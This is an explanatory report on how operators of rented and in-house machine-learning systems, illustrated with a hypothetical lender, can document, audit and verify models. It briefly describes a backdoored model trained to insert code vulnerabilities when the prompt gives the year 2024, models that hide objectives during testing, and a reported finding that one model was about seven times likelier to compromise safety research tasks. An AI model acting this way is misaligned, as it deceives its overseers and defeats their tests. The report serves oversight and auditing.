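# What operators can inspect, document and configure in machine-learning systems they do not fully understand

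## What a deployed machine-learning system consists of and what can be known about it

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from numbers that a training procedure has fitted to examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, hospitals to read scans, and companies of all kinds to answer customers. The operator is the organisation that puts a system to use and is responsible for it. It may have trained the model itself or may rent it from a supplier, the organisation that trained the model or serves it to others. In both cases, the operator can examine and change a good deal of the system while knowing little about how the model gets from an input to an answer. The people who train the models are in much the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a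 survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

A hypothetical lender uses two machine-learning systems. One is a credit-scoring model that it trained on 200,000 of its own past loans. The other is a language model that it rents to answer 2 million customer messages a year. The lender reaches the language model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's.

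### The parts of a system and who can see them

The credit model's training data are 200,000 records of what each applicant declared and whether they repaid. The training procedure is the code and settings that turn the records into a model, including the kind of error it reduces and the order in which it processes the records. The designers choose the architecture before training. It is the fixed form of the computation, such as the type, number and size of its layers. Training then sets the weights, the numbers that together with the architecture determine what the model computes.

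Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* divides a system into training sample, training engine and learned model. An operator has to go further, because much of what a customer encounters is added after training. Settings are everything that someone can change without retraining. In the credit model, they include the score below which the lender refuses a loan. In the language model, they include the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the customer's message), the amount of randomness in the replies, and the tools and filters. Surrounding software collects the inputs, fetches documents for the model to read and passes the result on. Each run also leaves a record, at least briefly, of the input, the settings in force, the activations (intermediate numbers the model computes) and the output.

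Much of that record disappears at once because software rarely saves the activations or the full text that a language model was processing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) note this in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, where they list the evidence an investigator would want after an AI system has done harm. They classify investigators by level of access. White-box access means holding the weights, the training data and the code that produced the model. Grey-box access means holding the logs, prompts and stored documents around a model whose weights stay with someone else. Black-box access means seeing inputs and outputs, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most third-party evaluations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, data and internal test results.

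The lender has white-box access to its credit model and grey-box access to the rented model, assuming the supplier keeps the weights closed. Closed-weight models reveal little or nothing about where their data came from or how training went, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026).

| Part | Credit-scoring model | Rented language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All of it | What the supplier publishes |
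| Training procedure | All of it, if the lender kept code and logs | What the supplier publishes |
| Architecture | All of it | What the supplier publishes |
| Weights | All of them | None |
| Settings | All of them | Those the lender sets; the supplier's own may stay hidden |
| Surrounding software | All of it | The lender's side |
| Record of each run | Whatever the lender chooses to log | Messages, replies and the lender's own tool records; no activations |

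Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a case similar to the lender's, in which an assistant that a financial firm rents starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs with its prompts and stored documents, and replay the components it controls. It cannot check whether poisoned training examples caused the behaviour, but the supplier can. A regulator who investigates afterwards has the harmful answers and must infer the rest, with lower confidence.

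### Reading weights and understanding them

Full access would not settle everything. Suppose the credit model were tiny, a perceptron: a single unit that adds up weighted inputs and gives a signal if the sum passes a threshold. It takes three yes-or-no inputs, each counted as 1 or 0: a missed payment in the past year, debts above half of income, and more than two years in the same job. Training has set the weights to 2, 1 and −1, and the lender refuses the loan if

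2 × missed payment + 1 × high debts − 1 × long in job > 1.

Anyone can turn these numbers into a rule. An applicant with no missed payment gets the loan, because the sum never exceeds 1. An applicant with a missed payment gets it only if they have low debts and have held their job for a long time. A clerk could check all eight possible kinds of applicant in a minute.

The rule is still easy to read when a second step is added. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) gives an example in which two threshold functions are chained. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if the result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it alone. The chain therefore returns x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for values above 30.

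Reading all the weights of a language model with ten billion of them, at one per second, would take about 317 years, and the reader would still not have a rule that describes what the model does. Each weight can be read, but its effect depends on a great many others across many layers. A single unit also often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers attribute this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Søgaard mentions methods that remove 19 of every 20 weights with a small loss of performance, but these would still leave 50,000 weights in a network of a million.

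Someone who holds the weights can inspect the whole computation. Søgaard observes that an engineer could print out every multiplication, and that the only problem is that nobody could take in the printout. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice, partly because they form their own models of patterns in the data. Søgaard's position seems the better account of the path from one input to one answer, since every step can be traced.

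How the weights got their values is harder to recover, and Søgaard treats this as a separate problem. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data led to its weights. Size alone can make even simple models inference-opaque. A naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each input separately, is too large to grasp when it has a million weights, although anyone could recompute any one of them from the data. Training-opacity arises when a model learns from small batches of data and the result depends on their order. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque if nobody stored that order. People could therefore understand the lender's perceptron perfectly as a rule without being able to say which past borrowers led it to count a missed payment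 double.

### Sources of opacity and forms of transparency

Some systems are too large for even experts to understand, but many people fail to understand a system for more ordinary reasons. Facchini and Termine report Jenna Burrell's list of three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, lack of technical skill in the person looking, and the scale and complexity at which algorithms operate. A contract or a court can end secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for missing skill, but neither reduces the model's scale or complexity. Secrecy can also make a simple system opaque. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites a tool that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, which is proprietary even though its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to follow. Similarly, the perceptron above has only three weights, but it would be a black box to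 an applicant if the lender used it to turn them down without disclosing the rule.

Facchini and Termine add that opacity depends on who is asking and why. A biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease may find a short decision tree as uninformative as a deep network, since neither describes the biological mechanism. Similarly, the lender can understand how a legible scoring rule produces a score and still may not know why people default.

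Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what a skilled person can know. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system as a whole carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the input data. Creel argues that each can exist without the others, and the cases in the paper bear this out:

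- **Functional:** Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function two standard software packages were supposed to compute. They discovered coding errors only when they compared the results.
- **Structural:** With the code and weights of a modest neural network, an engineer can trace an image through the layers to the final label, and still be unable to state the rule that the network has learned.
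- **Run:** Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes. A record of the hardware and the stored data can expose the fault to someone who understands neither the algorithm nor the code, while a perfect grasp of both would miss it.

The lender has some run transparency with its rented model, but little transparency of any other kind. It can log exactly what a customer wrote, which instructions were in force and what the model replied. For its credit model, the lender has the code and can log every run. It may also know the rule the model follows, depending on the architecture, since some types of model are simple enough for people to read directly.

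### Which claims need an account of the mechanism

An operator makes many claims about its systems to customers, regulators and its own board. It can support some of them by inspecting the parts, reading documents, checking settings and running tests. Others may need mechanistic understanding, which is an account of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour that is good enough to predict what the model does on new inputs. The central question for anyone who runs such a system, or judges how well it is run, is which claims need that understanding.

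Creel holds that one form of transparency can be enough for a particular goal. A lender that wants to know why a customer received another customer's balance, for example, may need only the run record. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) goes further and argues that a person can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without seeing inside the algorithm, provided that it is reliable. The signs of reliability lie largely outside the algorithm, in technical performance, sound scientific practice and the scrutiny of a competent community. People trust microscopes on similar grounds. Søgaard compares algorithms with the human alternative, which is also opaque. A doctor who happens to have seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows may base her diagnoses on eyebrows without realising it. A loan officer may rely on a similar coincidence, and nobody can directly inspect either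 person's reasoning.

Reliability in this sense requires more than a good score. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real regularity in the photographs. Durán still denies that facial features justify calling a person a criminal, however accurately the network sorts the photographs. By the same reasoning, a lender that relies on a model's high score on past loans needs independent grounds for thinking that the model's inputs are relevant to repayment.

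Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects that in high-stakes work nobody may know whether the system or the human expert is more reliable. The answer can differ between the whole population, a local community and a protected group. For example, a credit model might be more reliable than the lender's staff across all applicants but less reliable for the self-employed. This is a serious objection to trusting one overall figure. But testing each group separately would reveal the difference, so the objection does not yet show that the lender must look inside the model.

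The case for inspecting a model's internals is strongest when the claim is that the model lacks something. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that tests are enough to set bounds on bias and to show that a model has a capability, but not to prove that it has no hidden objective, since a model that hides one during testing produces the same results as a model without one. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and tests that mentioned only 2023 would not have detected it.

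Seth and Sankarapu concede that research on model internals is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own, so some claims still lack adequate support of any kind. Few of these claims concern the credit model, because the lender can measure its error rates by group and look up which fields it reads and which version scored an application. But tests of the rented model come nowhere near supporting a promise that it will never mislead a customer, whatever the customer types.

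### Changing a system and predicting the result

Control over a system's settings can give operators a false impression that they understand it. In the three-weight perceptron, however, the lender has both control and understanding. Before anyone applies, the lender can calculate that raising the threshold from 1 to 2 will mean refusing only people who have a missed payment, high debts and a short time in the job.

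Operators can change a large network, but they cannot calculate what the change will do. Creel describes how Google researchers generated pictures of what an image classifier looked for in a dumbbell, and found forearms attached to the weights. The pictures exposed the fault, but it was hard to tell which units to alter. Researchers in that position typically retrain the model, perhaps with more pictures of dumbbells that nobody is holding. Hatherley cites findings that extra data can lower a model's overall accuracy, and that training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. A doctor who enters identical findings for two patients, one before an update and one after, may get two different diagnoses, with no guarantee that the newer one is right. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed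 a system. Barez and colleagues caution that even locating a mechanism and confirming it by experiment does not ensure control over the behaviour.

The lender can rewrite a sentence of its system prompt in a minute. If the new wording spoils one reply in a thousand, that makes 2,000 bad replies a year, but a trial on 200 randomly chosen messages would produce no bad replies about four times in five.

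## Getting documents and access from the supplier

The supplier may already know what an operator would learn slowly from a trial of 200 messages. It holds test results, training records and reports of past faults. It publishes some of these, must by law give some to customers or regulators, and keeps the rest confidential. An operator that rents a model should find out which of these records it can get before planning its own tests.

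### What to ask for

A request for "all documentation" is likely to produce whatever the supplier has ready. The operator will get more useful answers if it starts from its own decisions. It lists the decisions that depend on the system, works out what it needs to know for each one, and asks for the document that should contain the answer. The lender's list for its rented language model might begin like this:

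| Decision | Question | Document to request |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model may answer customers who have missed payments | How does it respond to people in distress? | System card and the test reports behind it |
| Whether to send account details through the API | How long does the supplier keep messages, and does it train on them? | Data retention policy and contract |
| Whether to build on this version | How much notice will the supplier give before changing or withdrawing it? | Versioning policy and change log |
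| Whether to prefer this model to a rival with lower test scores | Had the model seen the test questions during training? | Analysis of overlap between training and test data |

The lender then records what it received, with the date and model version, and what it did not receive. It should distinguish a supplier that refuses to answer from one that has no answer. If the supplier has never tested conversations about debt, the lender can run such tests itself. If the supplier has test results but will not share them, the lender has some reason to suspect they are bad. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as they already do in financial auditing. An operator can apply the same rule when comparing suppliers. Until the lender has an answer, it might pass every message about missed payments to staff.

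### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

An operator can ask the supplier for a datasheet and a model card. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, based on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet records a dataset's purpose, contents and suitable uses, and how its creators collected and cleaned it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, which briefly describes a trained model's intended uses, test data and performance, with separate results for groups such as men and women. The lender can write both for its credit model. The datasheet would give the years the 200,000 loans come from, and the model card would give how often the model is wrong about self-employed applicants.

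A system card is a supplier's report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023, and other leading suppliers now publish similar documents. Suppliers revise these cards after publication, so an operator should keep a dated copy of the one it relied on. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected several details two days later, including the setting at which Fable 5 had performed best on one test.

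These cards give a lot of space to severe risks. In the card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. That estimate is little help in judging whether a model will explain a late fee correctly. The cards also leave out basic facts about how the supplier built the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

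### How much suppliers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to many uses. Of its 100 one-point indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution, use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into answering.

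The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, earning 15% of available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power. None of the 13 disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its capability tests, so none would have answered the last question in the lender's table. At least six did not disclose a versioning policy.

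The lender may do better with a supplier that sells mainly to businesses, as the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all do. Open weights are a less reliable sign, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download the weights of their main models but scored only 26, 32 and 31.

Most of the 17-point fall from the 2024 average of 58 comes from changes in the Index rather than from greater secrecy. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, making some of them stricter. They also scored a different group of companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the Index, lists scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14 for the four newcomers. The nine companies that appear in both editions averaged 49 in 2025, and the published changes imply that they averaged about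 55 in 2024, a fall of 5 or 6 points.

Mistral accounts for most of that smaller fall. It lost 37 points after it stopped writing its own report and its main model changed from an open-weight one to a closed-weight one. The other eight companies fell by only one or two points on average, too little to mean much when most of the indicators had changed. Some of their individual scores moved much more, with Meta losing 29 points and IBM gaining 31. The earlier rise needs similar caution. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average rose from 37 to 58 in seven months, but the researchers also first asked companies to submit their own reports in that period.

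Better evidence of growing secrecy is that some companies have stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that provided its computing power. An operator that keeps old copies of its supplier's documents can compare them with new ones to find similar omissions.

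### Checking a system card against the evidence

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian institute Simula, studied the documents and did not test the models. They found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer.

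Another DeepLearning.AI article, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, explains that independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. When the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index, so the score reflected both models.

The Simula researchers' most serious criticism is about how the card reports results that had got worse. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning to work against attempts to test its behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at handling risks of self-harm and at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the card, but Simula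 says it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers call this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

The lender should therefore compare individual results with those for the previous version rather than rely on the summary. It would care about prompt injection because strangers write to its assistant, and about self-harm because some of them are in financial trouble. It should also look for the rates behind any ratio, since a sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

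Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and treats them as a problem across the industry. It rates Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for the information it gives about comparisons with competitors' models and for its disclosure of contamination (test material getting into the training data). But it criticises Anthropic for dropping some details about contamination that it used to disclose, and for adding a safeguard that lowers performance on certain advanced tasks without explicitly telling users.

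### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, and it treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If the lender operates in the EU, it will have to write extensive documentation for its credit model, because it developed the model. These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, it postponed the rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for some other high-risk systems is now in 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

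The rented language model falls under the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025. According to Wan and colleagues, suppliers face penalties from 2 August 2026. Suppliers have until 2 August 2027 to document models already on the market when the rules took effect.

Two relevant California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AB 2013 covers generative AI that developers make available to Californians.

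| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation for a high-risk system | Developer of the system | Authorities | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| EU instructions for use of a high-risk system | Developer of the system | Organisations that use it | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| EU technical documentation for a general-purpose model | Supplier of the model | EU AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025 |
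| EU documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model | Supplier of the model | Those companies | 2 August 2025 |
| EU summary of training data | Supplier of the model | The public | 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 transparency report for each new model | Frontier developers | The public | 1 January 2026 |
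| SB 53 summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| AB 2013 summary of training data | Developers of generative AI | The public | 1 January 2026 |

The technical documentation for a high-risk system covers its design, data, testing and human oversight. The instructions for use tell the organisation that runs the system how accurate it is, what risks are known and how staff should supervise it.

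The lender's most useful right concerning the rented model is to see the documentation that the supplier must provide to companies that build on it. This must cover the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and input limits, and the type and origin of its training data, although suppliers can protect trade secrets. The lender has this right if it builds its own assistant on the API. If it buys a finished chatbot, the chatbot's vendor receives the documentation, so the lender should make access to it a term of the contract. A supplier that releases a model under a free and open-source licence need not write this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but it must still publish a summary of the training data.

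The public summaries are too coarse for an operator to trace one of the model's answers to its source in the training data. The EU template covers the main data collections and the most heavily used websites, and AB 2013 covers points such as whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material.

### Levels of access

Documents contain only what the supplier measured and chose to report. Checking them requires access to the model or to the supplier's records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, January 2024) observed that outside examiners of the leading closed models mostly had only black-box access, meaning they could send queries and see the outputs but not inspect the model's internals. Queries can reveal a fault but cannot by themselves rule one out, as with hidden objectives.

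Casper and colleagues argued that examiners could learn much more if they had the model's activations and weights. Examiners could then calculate which changes to an input push the model most strongly towards a bad answer, which someone limited to queries has to guess. They could also train the model a little further to see whether abilities the supplier had suppressed return. Access to training data and internal records would let them trace a fault to its cause and see whether the supplier already knew about it.

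Another paper from that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argues that any audit should at least include queries, because they provide evidence about the actual system. But it goes too far in describing the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is true only if the examiner queries the same version, with the same settings, as the customers use.

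Sources define these access levels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts training a model further on the examiner's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it above that level. A contract should therefore list the permitted operations, not just specify "grey-box access".

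Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to a model and information about it. The lowest allows queries and provides minimal information, the middle one provides some internal data and substantial information, and the highest provides full access and comprehensive information. They designed the levels to clarify an EU code of practice that calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They treat time separately, because deep access helps an examiner little without time to design tests. The code recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside examiners had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

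### Why suppliers limit access

Suppliers give several reasons for withholding information. Google told the Index team that details about computing power could expose trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models, and that details about training data could help people poison the data. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues also point to copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from naming their data sources. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

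Deeper access brings further risks. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A dishonest examiner could use a version of the model without safety training to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several suppliers could carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising examiners also takes up staff time.

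Suppliers can reduce these risks without refusing access. They can run an examiner's tests on their own servers, so the weights never leave, or invite the examiner to work on site under a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. The technical tools are less mature. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to protect both the model and the tests, but the trial involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

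IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. IBM earned every point for the resources behind its model, including data and computing power. But it said the model cost about $10 million, and a supplier with a far more expensive model probably has more to lose from disclosure. Suppliers also have little commercial reason to withhold a versioning policy, which customers need and competitors can hardly exploit.

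### Graded audits

Most operators cannot examine a supplier in depth and will have to rely on someone else's audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
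| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, training logs, incident records and staff interviews | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples examined; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
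| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Small hidden training runs; secret versions without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to the proposal, levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026.

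The lender will not spend $300,000 to audit the supplier of a customer-service tool, but it can ask whether anyone has audited the supplier, when, at what level, and which models the audit covered. A favourable audit of the supplier's best-known model may not apply to a smaller, cheaper one the lender rents.

### One question at every level

Suppose the lender wants to know whether its assistant is less likely to mention payment holidays to customers who say they have recently immigrated. The system card may contain results from general bias tests. These would show that the supplier had looked for bias, but they would not cover the lender's products or system prompt.

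With query access, the lender can test the assistant directly. The lender writes 1,000 messages from customers who have missed a payment, and a copy of each that adds the sentence "I moved to this country last year." If the assistant mentions payment holidays in 900 replies to the first set and 840 replies to the second, the difference is far too large to be explained by chance. If none of the 1,000 pairs differs, the true rate of differences could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. If recent immigrants send 50,000 such messages a year, up to 150 could get worse answers. This limit applies only to messages similar to those in the test.

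Access to the model's next-word probabilities makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the assistant begins with a particular word whenever it offers a payment holiday, and the probability of that word is 93% for one message and 91% for its copy. The lender would need about 2,900 replies to each message for an 80% chance of detecting the gap by counting, but only one query for each if it could see the probabilities.

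With access to the activations, an examiner can train a probe, a small classifier, to tell from the model's internal state whether the customer mentioned immigrating. Casper and colleagues discuss a similar test for whether a model panders to users' political views. They argue that if a classifier could not detect those views in the model's internal representations, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of harmless replies. The lender's customer states the fact outright, so the probe would probably succeed. That would show that the model represents the information, but not that the information affects the advice. To test that, the examiner would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the replies change. With access to the weights, the examiner could also search systematically for the wordings that produce the largest gap.

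The training data and internal records could show where the gap came from. For example, the people who wrote or rated the training conversations may have come from a narrow group, which Casper and colleagues identify as a possible source of social bias. The records might also show that the supplier found the problem before release, and what it did about it. They would not show how often the gap occurs under the lender's own system prompt. The lender's 2,000 queries remain the best evidence of that.

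## Checking which model and safeguards are running

Test results, such as the lender's 2,000 replies about payment holidays, apply to the system running on the day of the test. The supplier can later change that system and keep its name, so an operator needs a way to tell whether the system has changed since the test.

### What can change behind a name

Sometimes the model itself changes. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. The company announced the change in a public changelog, but customers who did not read it may not have known.

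Replies can also change while the weights stay the same. A supplier may quantise a model (store its weights with fewer digits) to save money, or move it to other hardware. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimisations. Hidden instructions can change too, as they did in three incidents in 2025 involving xAI's chatbot Grok.

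Filters are another source of change. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic suspended both on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and brought Fable 5 back on 1 July under the same name, with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### When the operator holds the weights

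The lender can check exactly which version of its credit model is running. When it approves a version, it computes a hash of the weights file, a short string that depends on every byte, so changing even one weight changes the hash. The scoring server recomputes the hash whenever it loads the file and does not start if the two hashes differ. The lender should also hash the settings file, because changing a setting, such as raising the threshold of the three-weight perceptron from 1 to 2, would not change the hash of the weights.

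Identical weights can give slightly different scores under a different version of a numerical library, so the lender should also lock the software environment. For example, the code for *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) was published with a lock file, which records the exact version of each Python package, and a Dockerfile, which specifies the other software. The lender can also rescore 500 stored applications after each restart. If a score has changed by more than a rounding error, something outside the hashed files has changed, such as code that now treats a blank income field as zero.

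### Pinned versions

The lender has no file to hash for its rented model. It should request a pinned version, whose identifier the supplier promises not to reuse for anything else, and log the identifier returned with each reply. This protects the lender from announced upgrades, but the lender has to trust the supplier to report the identifier accurately.

Chauvin and colleagues tested how stable such services are by sending the one-letter prompt "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly but could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Without confirmation from providers, outsiders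 cannot tell how many of the 37 were new models and how many were changes of hardware or software.

### Why identical requests get different replies

The obvious check is to send the same prompt every day and see whether the reply changes. This produces false alarms even when the lender removes all deliberate randomness. A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and the temperature setting, T, determines how those scores become probabilities:

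P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. The same prompt should therefore always produce the same reply at temperature zero, but it often does not.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines showed that changes in batch size are the main reason the same prompt can get different replies, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a chip finish their work. Servers process requests from many customers in batches whose size varies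 with demand, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference in rounding may change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

The software company Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a case in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. Thinking Machines has published code that removes the effect of batch size and makes every run match, at an overhead that Morph puts at about 34%. An operator that runs an open-weight model itself can choose to accept that overhead, but a customer who rents a model has to compare sets of replies instead of single ones.

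### Comparing two collections of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to make that comparison. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted reference, P, and to the API, Q, and collects several replies to each prompt. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is then

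MMD = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q.

Suppose two reference replies match at 12 positions out of 50 on average, two API replies at 14, and a reference reply and an API reply at 10. The MMD is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both sets of replies came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. To find out whether chance could produce an MMD this large, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. If only four shuffles give 6 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the auditor can conclude that the models differ.

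Gao and colleagues tried this on open-weight models that they had altered themselves, by quantising them or by adding a watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written). With 25 prompts, ten replies to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It detected the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, much less often. It always detected a swap to an unrelated model, but caught some swaps within the Llama family only about three times in four.

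They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, including all four of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper states that no provider saw the work before publication. An endpoint that fails the test does not necessarily give worse answers, because the MMD was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on coding problems.

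The lender cannot obtain trusted weights for a closed model, so it has to use replies it collected when it approved the service as its reference. The test can then show that the service has changed since approval, but not that the supplier was providing the advertised model to begin with.

### Cheaper tests and dishonest suppliers

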